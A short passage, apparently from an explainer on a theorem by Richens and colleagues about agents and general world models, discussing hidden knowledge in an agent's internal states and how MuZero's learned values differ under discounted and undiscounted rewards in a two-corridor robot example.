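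A network that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may still have a general model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may contain knowledge that its choices don't reveal, for instance if it plans badly, and that probing its internal states might find that knowledge. MuZero also learns values, which can reveal more than actions do. With discounted rewards, the robot's value would differ between the two corridors, because ten steps take about 11 attempts on average in one and 100 in the other. With the undiscounted final result that MuZero uses in board games, both values would be 1.
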